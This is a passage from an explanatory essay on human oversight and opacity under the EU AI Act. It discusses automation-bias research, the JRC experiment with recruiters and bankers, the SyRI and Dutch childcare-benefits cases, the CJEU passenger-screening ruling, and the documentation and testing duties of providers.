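They then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank in the refused-loan example will therefore have to make an assessment once the high-risk duties apply. The supermarket will not, because the duty does not cover private employers hiring their own staff, regardless of how many applicants their software sorts. This is an odd gap in a law with human-centric aims, since being refused a job can matter as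 much as being refused a loan.

### What Article 14 requires

Apart from a right to an explanation, the rejected man's main protection under the Act is human oversight. A high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The 2026 amendment did not change these rules, judging by the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that marks amended passages.

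Article 14 requires people to confirm individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 26(2), the deployer must in turn assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the supermarket's software, the two sets of duties might look like this.

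| The overseer must be able to | The software firm (provider) would | The supermarket (deployer) would |
|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | test the software, disclose that it underrates people with career breaks, and flag sudden shifts in its rankings | train recruiters to use this information and give them time to do so |
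| (b) remain aware of automation bias | warn of it, and perhaps ask for the recruiter's own view before showing the score | arguably, train recruiters about it and limit their workload |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | explain what a score of 73 means and supply any interpretation tools | choose recruiters who can use them |
| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | let recruiters open and move up any CV, including number 212 | give recruiters the authority to do so |
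| (e) intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | provide a stop function that preserves the applications | decide who may use it and how hiring goes on by hand |

Recruiters may be able to satisfy point (a) even if the software is a black box. They can know that it underrates people with career breaks without being able to follow how it ranked a particular applicant. Point (c) refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that the legislators did not expect a full account of every output. Point (d) lets recruiters override the software's judgement, but they may never do so. If they only look at the top 30 names, they will not see the man in 212th place, let alone override the software's judgement of him.

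Adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification are explicit about this. However, the exemption for Annex III systems without significant risk can cover a system that only supports an assessment a human has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that people may rely too heavily on a system that was only meant to support them, and that the provider itself judges whether the exemption applies before the sale. The supermarket's supplier could hardly use the exemption, because its software profiles applicants, but suppliers of other tools could.

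### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is the only psychological bias that the Act names. It leads people to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow its advice even though other evidence contradicts it. But when the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, tested human oversight on professionals, over-reliance was not the main problem.

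For the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023 to play the applicants. To simulate work, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. To simulate borrowing, each received 100 points, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. They could then repay any amount from nothing to the full 300. On average, applicants completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

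The researchers used these results to train two models for hiring and two for lending. In each pair, the "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 92 to 84.5 per cent in lending and from about 91 to 84.5 per cent in hiring. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

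In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals chose among the applicants. Half worked in human resources and half in banking, and they were split almost equally between the two countries. In total, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Those with an AI also saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for every characteristic it used. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

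They largely ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. This cost them money, according to calculations in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

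| | Bankers: average points repaid | Recruiters: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Generic AI: applicants they chose | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI: applicants it recommended | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI: applicants they chose | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI: applicants it recommended | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and the AI's advice did not improve their choices. The figures for the recommended applicants probably overstate the AI's performance, because the models were applied to the same people whose results were used to train them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate test set and may have overestimated how well the models would work on new people.

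The headline finding is that oversight does not prevent discrimination, but the detailed results are more complicated. Before choosing, 51 per cent of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, and only 17 per cent called gender irrelevant. But those who decided without AI slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over a man about 54 per cent of the time, other things being equal. They also favoured their compatriots. Being from the other country lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen by about 3.5 percentage points.

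The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The full report's finding is narrower. It finds this reversal among male professionals, but across the whole sample it finds that both AIs reduced the disadvantage for men, so the machine's bias towards men partly offset the humans' bias towards women.

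The results for nationality were different. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so there was no sign that the AI helped them to discriminate more precisely.

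The professionals had little insight into this. Those with the fair AI rated it no fairer than the others rated the generic one, although the researchers had told them what each did. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more often. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants described their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

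The professionals had the power described in point (d) of Article 14 to reject the machine's advice, and they used it freely, but often to suit their own preferences. This is a problem for anyone who regards the power to override as a safeguard in itself. However, the task was artificial, since recruiters do not normally choose between two strangers on the basis of six facts, one of them income. A professional who uses the same software every day may also come to rely on it far more. Because so few people followed either AI closely, the experiment had little chance of finding a difference between the two systems.

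More importantly, the experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone. The results show that the humans let through some of the generic AI's bias, but not how much they stopped. They probably stopped a good deal, since they departed from its advice so often. Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions remain scarce.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that the EU should stop relying on individual overseers. It recommends a wider system that would monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, show decision-makers data on their own biases, and provide guidelines on when to override the AI.

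### Whether oversight legitimises flawed systems

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), published before the AI Act became law, surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably, and that together they make matters worse by reassuring people about systems that governments should not use.

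The first part of the argument rests on evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, they frequently do so to detain people whom the algorithm would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to catch the mistakes of an algorithm that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

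The second part is about what happens when policymakers assume that oversight works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the tool's errors and biases, but allowed it on condition that judges used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the concerns about it remain if it is. Relying on judges' discretion allowed the court to avoid deciding whether the tool was good enough.

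Human oversight can also shift the blame onto the people using a system. After facial recognition software in Detroit led to the arrest of the wrong man, the software's makers blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds that the people who chose to buy and use such a system were more responsible than the officers.

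Some evidence does support human oversight. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, concludes from its work on lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A loan officer may know, for instance, that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave. These findings are compatible with Green's, since people might do well when they have information the software lacks but badly when they only second-guess its predictions.

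The charge fits the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions better than it fits the AI Act, because an organisation can try to escape the GDPR rule by adding someone to rubber-stamp the results. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk even with a person added, and the duties on accuracy and data quality still apply in full. The legislators made oversight an extra safeguard for the risks that persist despite those duties, although a provider might still be tempted to leave more of the risk for the overseer to catch. The point about blame is harder to answer, since a recruiter with only an hour to review 300 applications is easy to blame for errors they had little time to catch.

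Green would keep human oversight and allow some government algorithms, but he proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 resembles the first step, but the deployer only has to describe its oversight, not prove that it works, and it notifies an authority instead of asking permission.

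### What the Act can require about automation bias

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why the legislators chose automation bias and left out algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human. The omission looks unfortunate because researchers diagnosed algorithm aversion in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have cared more about keeping power in human hands than about avoiding every error. If so, wrongly rejecting a machine's advice would count as the lesser evil, though it would still harm people such as an applicant whom a recruiter wrongly turns down against the software's advice.

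Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This wording also causes difficulties, because a provider could try to comply with a single line in the manual, such as "Users may rely too much on this system." Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a measure that leaves people as prone to the bias as before does not meet that standard.

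Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and accountability, which are largely in the deployer's hands. The deployer's duties under Article 26 do not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the two articles together, so that the "competence, training and authority" which the deployer must ensure would include awareness of the bias. They call this interpretation plausible, and it fits the text well, but no court has yet ruled on it.

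Proving a breach would be difficult. If a recruiter accepts a bad ranking, the cause might be automation bias, haste, prejudice or an honest judgement, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a single decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. If a recruiter approved 40 rankings in two minutes, for example, that would suggest they had barely reviewed them.

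Sometimes people do not even agree on what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. The tool then picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer may look at the candidates and consider the result fair, while EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. A recruiter who accepts the tool's selection has shown automation bias only if the selection was wrong, and the three standards may give different answers about whether it was.

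As a remedy, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards on oversight should refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, including all relevant biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. They also warn that meeting the Act's oversight duties does not guarantee that a bank complies with the GDPR. After the EU Court of Justice's ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, a decision can still count as automated if a person formally makes it but a machine's score is decisive.

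### Testing whether oversight works

In March 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine that argued for compulsory tests of human oversight, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The car nominally had a human overseer, but a trial with ordinary operators on a closed track could have shown how little protection this provided.

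*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether human oversight meets legal requirements. An auditor with a checklist would check whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap, but a company could satisfy every item and still have overseers who miss most errors. The alternative is to count how often overseers notice and correct bad outputs while monitoring the system for a set period. Such tests need specialists and time, and the results may not apply to another workplace or the next version of the software. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing people only when a checklist gives no clear result.

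A simple calculation shows why counting overrides is not enough. Let w be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly reverses. The error rate after oversight is

w(1 − h) + f(1 − w)

Oversight therefore reduces errors only if hw is greater than f(1 − w).

Suppose the supermarket's software gets 20 of 100 applicants wrong. One recruiter corrects 12 of the 20 mistakes but reverses 8 of the 80 correct results, which leaves 16 errors. Another also corrects 12 mistakes but reverses 24 correct results, which leaves 32 errors. The second recruiter might look more vigilant because they override the software more often, but the applicants would be better off with no oversight.

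Now suppose the supplier improves the software so that it gets only 5 of 100 applicants wrong. If the first recruiter still corrects 60 per cent of the mistakes and reverses 10 per cent of the correct results, the errors rise from 5 to between 11 and 12. This illustrates Green's contradiction, that software becomes harder for a human to improve on as it gets better.

The calculation counts all errors equally, but rejecting a good applicant because of a disability is worse than interviewing an unsuitable one. A supermarket might therefore reasonably accept more errors overall to prevent a few such rejections. A tester also cannot count errors where people disagree about what is fair. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

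Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, though it does not expressly require such tests. If overseers in a provider's own trials kept acting like the second recruiter, the provider would have to redesign the oversight or keep the system off the market.

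## What makes an AI system a black box

Whether an overseer can catch a system's errors depends partly on why the system is hard to follow. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*. In the supermarket example, the software firm may keep its ranking method secret, it may have disclosed the method in a form that recruiters can't read, or the method may be so large and intricate that the firm's own engineers can't follow how it ranked a given applicant 212th.

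### Three kinds of opacity and their remedies

Deliberate secrecy is, in principle, the simplest kind of opacity to remedy, because somebody knows how the system works and could disclose it. Companies want to keep their methods from competitors, and sometimes claim trade secrets even against the customers concerned. Authorities fear that people will learn to evade their checks. If they have a good reason for secrecy, they can disclose the information confidentially to a judge or an auditor.

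Opacity that comes from a lack of expertise depends on the observer. An analyst can easily read a logistic regression, while a clerk in the same bank may not understand it. Training, a plain-language summary or an intermediary such as an expert witness will help the clerk, but disclosing more of the same material will not.

The third kind of opacity comes from the scale and complexity of learned models. Burrell traced it to a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts many variables at once, and human reasoning, which handles a few at a time. Disclosing how a model works or training people to understand it does not remove this mismatch. The people responsible for a system can choose a simpler model, produce an approximate explanation afterwards, or test how the system behaves without explaining individual outputs.

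A remedy for one kind of opacity can be useless against another. If a law forced a bank to publish a very complex scoring model, fraudsters might study it, but a refused applicant would still not understand the decision. It is also a mistake to accept complexity as an excuse for withholding something simple. The Berlin bank, for example, could not use that excuse because it had defined its credit-card rules itself.

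### From three weights to billions

Suppose the woman whose bank refused her a loan had received a score from this formula:

score = 600 − 40 × (missed payments) − 2 × (debt as a percentage of annual income) + 5 × (years in current job)

The bank lends to anyone with at least 500 points. The applicant has missed two payments, owes 30 per cent of her annual income and has been in her job for six years, so she scores 600 − 80 − 60 + 30 = 490. The clerk can tell her that the missed payments took 80 points off her score, and that with only one missed payment she would have had 530 points and got the loan. The formula lets her see and dispute the 40-point penalty for each missed payment, though it does not show that the penalty is fair.

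The bank might predict defaults more accurately with an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the debt above 25 per cent of income?", in which each answer determines the next question. A tree of depth six has at most six questions on any path and up to 2⁶ = 64 end points, each worth a small number of points. One tree fits on a page, but an ensemble of 500 has up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 end points.

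The software scores the woman by working through up to 3,000 questions and adding up 500 numbers. The analyst can print them all. The printout might show that tree 88 took off 0.4 points because she had missed a payment and owed more than 25 per cent of her income, while tree 301 added 0.2 points because she had missed a payment but had kept her job for over five years. The effect of a missed payment is no longer fixed, but depends on her other answers and varies from tree to tree. The printout records the calculation completely and accurately, but it does not give her a reason that she could understand or dispute.

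Publishing a neural network's weights makes them public but doesn't make the network any less complex. Some networks, including many large language models, have billions of weights, and reading seven billion at one per second would take about 222 years. Anyone can download the weights of certain models and inspect each one, but a single weight is just a number, such as 0.0173, and doesn't by itself explain an output. Researchers can work out what some parts of these networks do, but they can't yet explain them fully.

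A model's opacity also depends on the question being asked. Someone with access to any of the three models can quickly find out whether nationality is an input. To find out whether the network treats immigrants worse, an engineer would do better to run 10,000 applications through it than to read its weights. Explaining why this woman scored 490, by contrast, gets much harder as models grow.

### The black-box passage in the 2019 guidelines

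The Commission's expert group addressed this problem under explicability, one of its four ethical principles. It wrote that explaining why a model generated a particular output, and which combination of inputs contributed to it, "is not always possible". It called these cases "black box" algorithms and said they needed special attention. The group said other measures may then be required, such as traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities, "provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights".

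Each of the three measures would help the loan applicant. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes behind a decision, so the bank could discover that it had used another customer's debts by mistake. Auditability, as the European Commission summarises it, makes it possible to assess the algorithms, data and design processes, which could reveal that the score is much less accurate for immigrants. She would learn how often the score is wrong from communication about the system's capabilities. But if the data are correct and the audit finds no problems, she still will not know why the bank refused her.

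The group wanted the degree of explicability to depend on the context and on how serious the consequences of an error would be. It contrasted shopping recommendations with systems that assess whether a prisoner should get parole. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it wrote that people should be able to demand a suitable explanation of the decision-making process whenever a system significantly affects their lives. This is hard to reconcile with the black-box passage unless a general account of the process can sometimes count as suitable, which a refused borrower might reasonably dispute.

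The group's definition of a black box covers only the third kind of opacity, where nobody can explain the output. It excludes a simple model that its owner keeps secret, although the person affected is equally unable to find out how the model produced its output.

### SyRI, a model the state kept secret

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. A predecessor, which ended in 2010, was called the "black box". SyRI linked files from different authorities, and its rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and civic integration. If the model found an increased risk, the ministry could issue a risk report that marked someone as worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to tell that person, and the report could stay in a register for two years.

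Civil-society groups, joined by a trade union federation, took the state to court. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court based its judgment on Article 8 of that convention, which protects private life. The court interpreted the article in light of EU data protection principles.

The state described SyRI's model as a simple decision tree. Each risk indicator earned points, less probable indicators earned more, and only cases that reached a fixed cut-off counted as potential hits. If that description was accurate, SyRI was more like the three-weight score than a neural network, and an official could have explained a hit in a few sentences. But the state would not disclose the model or its indicators, because citizens might then adjust their behaviour.

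This secrecy also hid whether SyRI was complex. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had likened SyRI to deep learning and self-learning systems. The government replied that it was neither, but the court could not check this. It accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but found that the legislation allowed for it.

The court objected to SyRI's lack of safeguards, not to risk profiles as such, and it agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life. It found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the model had arrived at it. It also saw a risk that SyRI would inadvertently draw biased links with poverty or immigrant background, because the system could process so much data and used risk profiles. Without insight into the model, the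 court could not assess whether the safeguards sufficiently reduced that risk. The authorities had so far used SyRI only in "problem districts", but the court did not consider this disproportionate in itself. Staff checked for false positives, but the court found this insufficient because the final selection was secret too. It also criticised the huge range of data and the absence of an independent review before each project.

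The state could have removed this kind of opacity through disclosure. The court wanted insight into the indicators and the model or, failing that, further legal safeguards to compensate. It refused to order the state to hand over the models, partly because the claimants could use a separate administrative procedure. The claimants therefore defeated the SyRI legislation without learning how its model worked.

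### The childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch childcare-benefits affair involved a model that did learn. The state pays a large part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes, and settles the final amount later. For years the tax authorities reclaimed benefits from parents who had made small mistakes or none. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the affair harmed tens of thousands of parents and children and drove some families into poverty and bankruptcy.

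A month after Amnesty International's report, the state secretary for finance described the model in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The benefits office used the model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which new or amended claims for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check by hand. The model learned from thousands of claims that staff had already found correct or incorrect. For each indicator, such as the distance between home and childcare, it calculated the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect claims and gave the indicator a weight. The thresholds and weights changed as staff added examples. A manager from the consultancy Deloitte said part of the firm's assignment was to help make an existing model self-learning, according to testimony published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede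 Kamer, 2023).

Every month the model gave each pending claim a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. The office passed the highest-scoring claims to caseworkers, as many as they had time for. The caseworkers decided the claims themselves, but they didn't know the scores or why they had been given a particular file. This might have helped them to judge with an open mind, but it also meant they couldn't notice when the model had picked a case for a bad reason.

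All three kinds of opacity were present. The authorities were secretive, and Amnesty International found that parents who asked what information was wrong or which document was missing often got no answer. The office also lacked expertise, since it had hardly any experience with such models and at first no data department of its own. Finally, the model was complex. In a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* from the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), sent twelve days after the first, the state secretary explained that the indicators strengthened or weakened one another. Two people registered at an address might be either a single parent and a child or two childless adults, so the model combined that number with the number of children there. If analysts removed one indicator, the others would shift. According to the letter, this was why nobody could state how much any single indicator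 had contributed to the scores over the years.

The authorities could still learn a good deal about the model without explaining any individual score. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the official follow-up, compared the people whom staff had checked after the model selected them with everyone who received the benefit. Staff checked about 79,000 people this way from 2014 to 2019, some of them more than once. The table gives averages for childcare benefit from 2015 onwards, except in the last row, which gives medians.

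| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Years since activation of the applicant's citizen service number | 2 | 28 |

On these figures, recipients without Dutch nationality were roughly six times as likely to be selected as those with it. This is partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. But until October 2018 the childcare model also used Dutch nationality as an indicator, and not having it raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority needed to know only that the office was using the indicator, not how much weight it had in each month.

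Removing nationality did not solve the problem, because the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which everyone registered in the Netherlands receives, to estimate how long they had lived in the country. A report published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) concluded that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect.

Only part of the affair can be blamed on a black box. Some parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, and those investigations did not use the model. Until October 2019 the office also applied the law so strictly that a family could lose the entire benefit over one missing document or a small unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The caseworker who made such a decision knew what was missing and could have told the parents. Withholding that information was ordinary secrecy, which a fully interpretable model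 would not have ended.

A high score could hurt a family before anyone had found a mistake, though the sources disagree about how selection itself affected payments. Amnesty International wrote that it led to their immediate suspension. According to the state secretary's first letter, new claimants waited up to several months for their money, while existing claimants kept receiving the old amount and waited only for the increase they had asked for.

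The model may also have reinforced its own errors. It was trained on caseworkers' verdicts, including those on people whom the fraud team had placed on a watchlist, and many of these verdicts applied the law too strictly, in the government's current view. The model therefore learned to predict whom the office would penalise, not necessarily who was claiming wrongly.

### Passenger screening and the right to a remedy

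The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt directly with self-learning systems in *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022). A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the national law that implemented the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive. The directive lets special police units screen airline bookings for possible terrorists and serious criminals by checking the bookings against databases or "pre-determined criteria", such as a suspicious combination of route and payment method. The court noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be false matches.

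The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. In paragraphs 194 and 195 it gave two arguments against certain uses of AI. The first concerns systems that change themselves:

1. The directive allows screening only against criteria that are set in advance.
2. Some self-learning systems can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review.
3. Criteria that change in this way are not set in advance.
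4. The directive therefore rules out such systems.

The second argument concerns opacity:

1. The directive requires a human to review every match individually, and requires that the lawfulness of the screening can be monitored.
2. AI is opaque, so it may be impossible to know why a program produced a match.
3. If nobody can know this, the review and the monitoring risk becoming pointless.
4. The passenger may then also be unable to challenge the match in court, in particular as discriminatory.
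5. The use of such technology may therefore deprive passengers of the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The second premise of the second argument does not hold for all AI. A training program could have produced the three-weight credit score, which anyone can read. The two arguments also apply to different systems. A simple formula that updates its own weights every night is self-learning but readable, while a large neural network whose weights stay fixed during use is opaque but no longer self-learning.

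The court was more lenient about secrecy. While the authorities are handling a case, they need not show the passenger the criteria, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. The difference makes sense because a judge can read secret reasons in the file, but the file won't contain the reasons for a match if nobody can understand them. In the SyRI case, the Dutch state had not shown its model even to the judges.

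The scope of the ruling is disputed. On a narrow reading, it only interprets the words "pre-determined criteria" in one directive, and only excludes systems that rewrite their criteria without human control. The AI Act, adopted two years after the judgment, gives this reading some support because it regulates AI that assesses the security risk posed by travellers as high-risk, instead of banning all such systems. On a broad reading, the second argument applies wherever EU law guarantees a remedy, since Article 47 is not confined to air travel and a benefit claimant needs reasons as much as a passenger does.

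In a February 2023 ruling on automated data analysis by the police, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court cited the passage on opacity, but treated self-learning systems as a potentially more serious intrusion that requires stricter safeguards, rather than as always forbidden.

The narrow reading fits the court's prohibition better, but the broad one fits its reasons. Suppose a police unit trained a large neural network on old bookings, fixed its weights and had an official approve each new version. The first argument would barely apply, because the network could no longer change its criteria unsupervised. The second would apply in full, because the official could test the network on thousands of bookings, approve it, and still be unable to tell a passenger or a judge why it had flagged that passenger.

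## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems that cannot be fully explained

A company that makes hiring software can, like that police unit, have a network it can test but not explain. Suppose the firm that supplies the supermarket's CV-ranking software rebuilds it as a large neural network. The new version estimates the probability that each applicant would pass an interview and ranks applicants by that score. The man who cared for his father scores 0.40 and comes 212th again, and the firm's engineers cannot say why. Sorting CVs is an Annex III use, so once the high-risk duties apply, the firm will have to complete a series of legal steps for the software. Most of these steps concern the system as a whole, and the firm can complete those without explaining the man's score.

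### Risk management and accuracy

Article 9 requires the firm to manage risks for as long as the software is in use. The firm must first identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce these risks through the design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and inform deployers about them. It must also test the software before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance.

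The firm can test the network without understanding it. It could take 2,000 old CVs, add a three-year career break to a copy of each, and run both versions through the software. If the copies scored 0.12 lower on average, the firm would know that the network penalises career breaks, even if nobody could find the weights responsible. It could then retrain the network and repeat the test.

However, people can only test for problems they already suspect. An engineer reading a short points formula might find an unexpected penalty for part-time work, but could not find one by reading the network. The legal duty has a similar limit, because a penalty that nobody could reasonably have foreseen may not breach Article 9, at least until complaints or monitoring reveal it.

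Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the software's life, but it gives no figures. Opacity doesn't prevent a firm from measuring accuracy. In hiring, accuracy is difficult to measure even with a readable model, because the firm only knows the interview results of people whom recruiters invited, so it can't check whether the man in 212th place would have passed.

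Accuracy is also harder to measure for small groups. If the firm's test data include 400 carers and the software predicts correctly for 80 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With only 25 carers, it is about 16 points, so the true figure could be below 70 per cent.

Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unusual inputs. The related duty on cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to make a model go wrong. An applicant might, for example, hide impressive keywords in white text on a white page. The firm can try many such tricks and block the ones that work, but it cannot try every possible CV, and its engineers cannot show from the structure of a large network that no other trick would work.

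### Documentation and logs

Before the sale, the firm must also write the technical documentation required by Article 11 and keep it up to date. National authorities can request it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, main design choices, training data, test reports and accuracy for particular groups. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

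A provider can supply nearly all of this for a neural network, because most of it describes what people did and what they measured. The difficulty is with one item, which requires the provider to describe what the system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". The annex doesn't define "parameters". If the word means the network's weights, nobody can meaningfully describe millions of them one by one. If it means the inputs, such as years of experience, the provider can at least estimate how much each one affects scores on average. Only the second reading gives an authority useful information. Neither reading requires the provider to document the reasons for individual scores.

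Article 12 requires the software to record events automatically. The logs must help people spot risks and significant changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the input data that led to a match. The supermarket and its supplier must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

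A good log could show that version 3.2 of the software scored the man's CV at 10:14, that it misread the end date of his last job, and that no recruiter opened the file. The misread date might explain the result. If the software had read everything correctly, the log would show only that these inputs produced a score of 0.40. The engineers could still use the log to rerun his CV with one fact changed, if the firm had kept the input and that version of the model.

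### Who checks before and after the sale

The last step before sale is the conformity assessment. Under Article 43(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers of most Annex III systems use "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (an outside organisation authorised to carry out such assessments). This rule covers hiring software, so the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that it developed the software as documented. According to the text of Annex VI in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*, it then declares compliance "on its sole responsibility". The provider also signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the software in an EU database.

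This self-assessment would matter less if the requirements were precise, because anyone could then check the result. But two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a system is sufficiently transparent.

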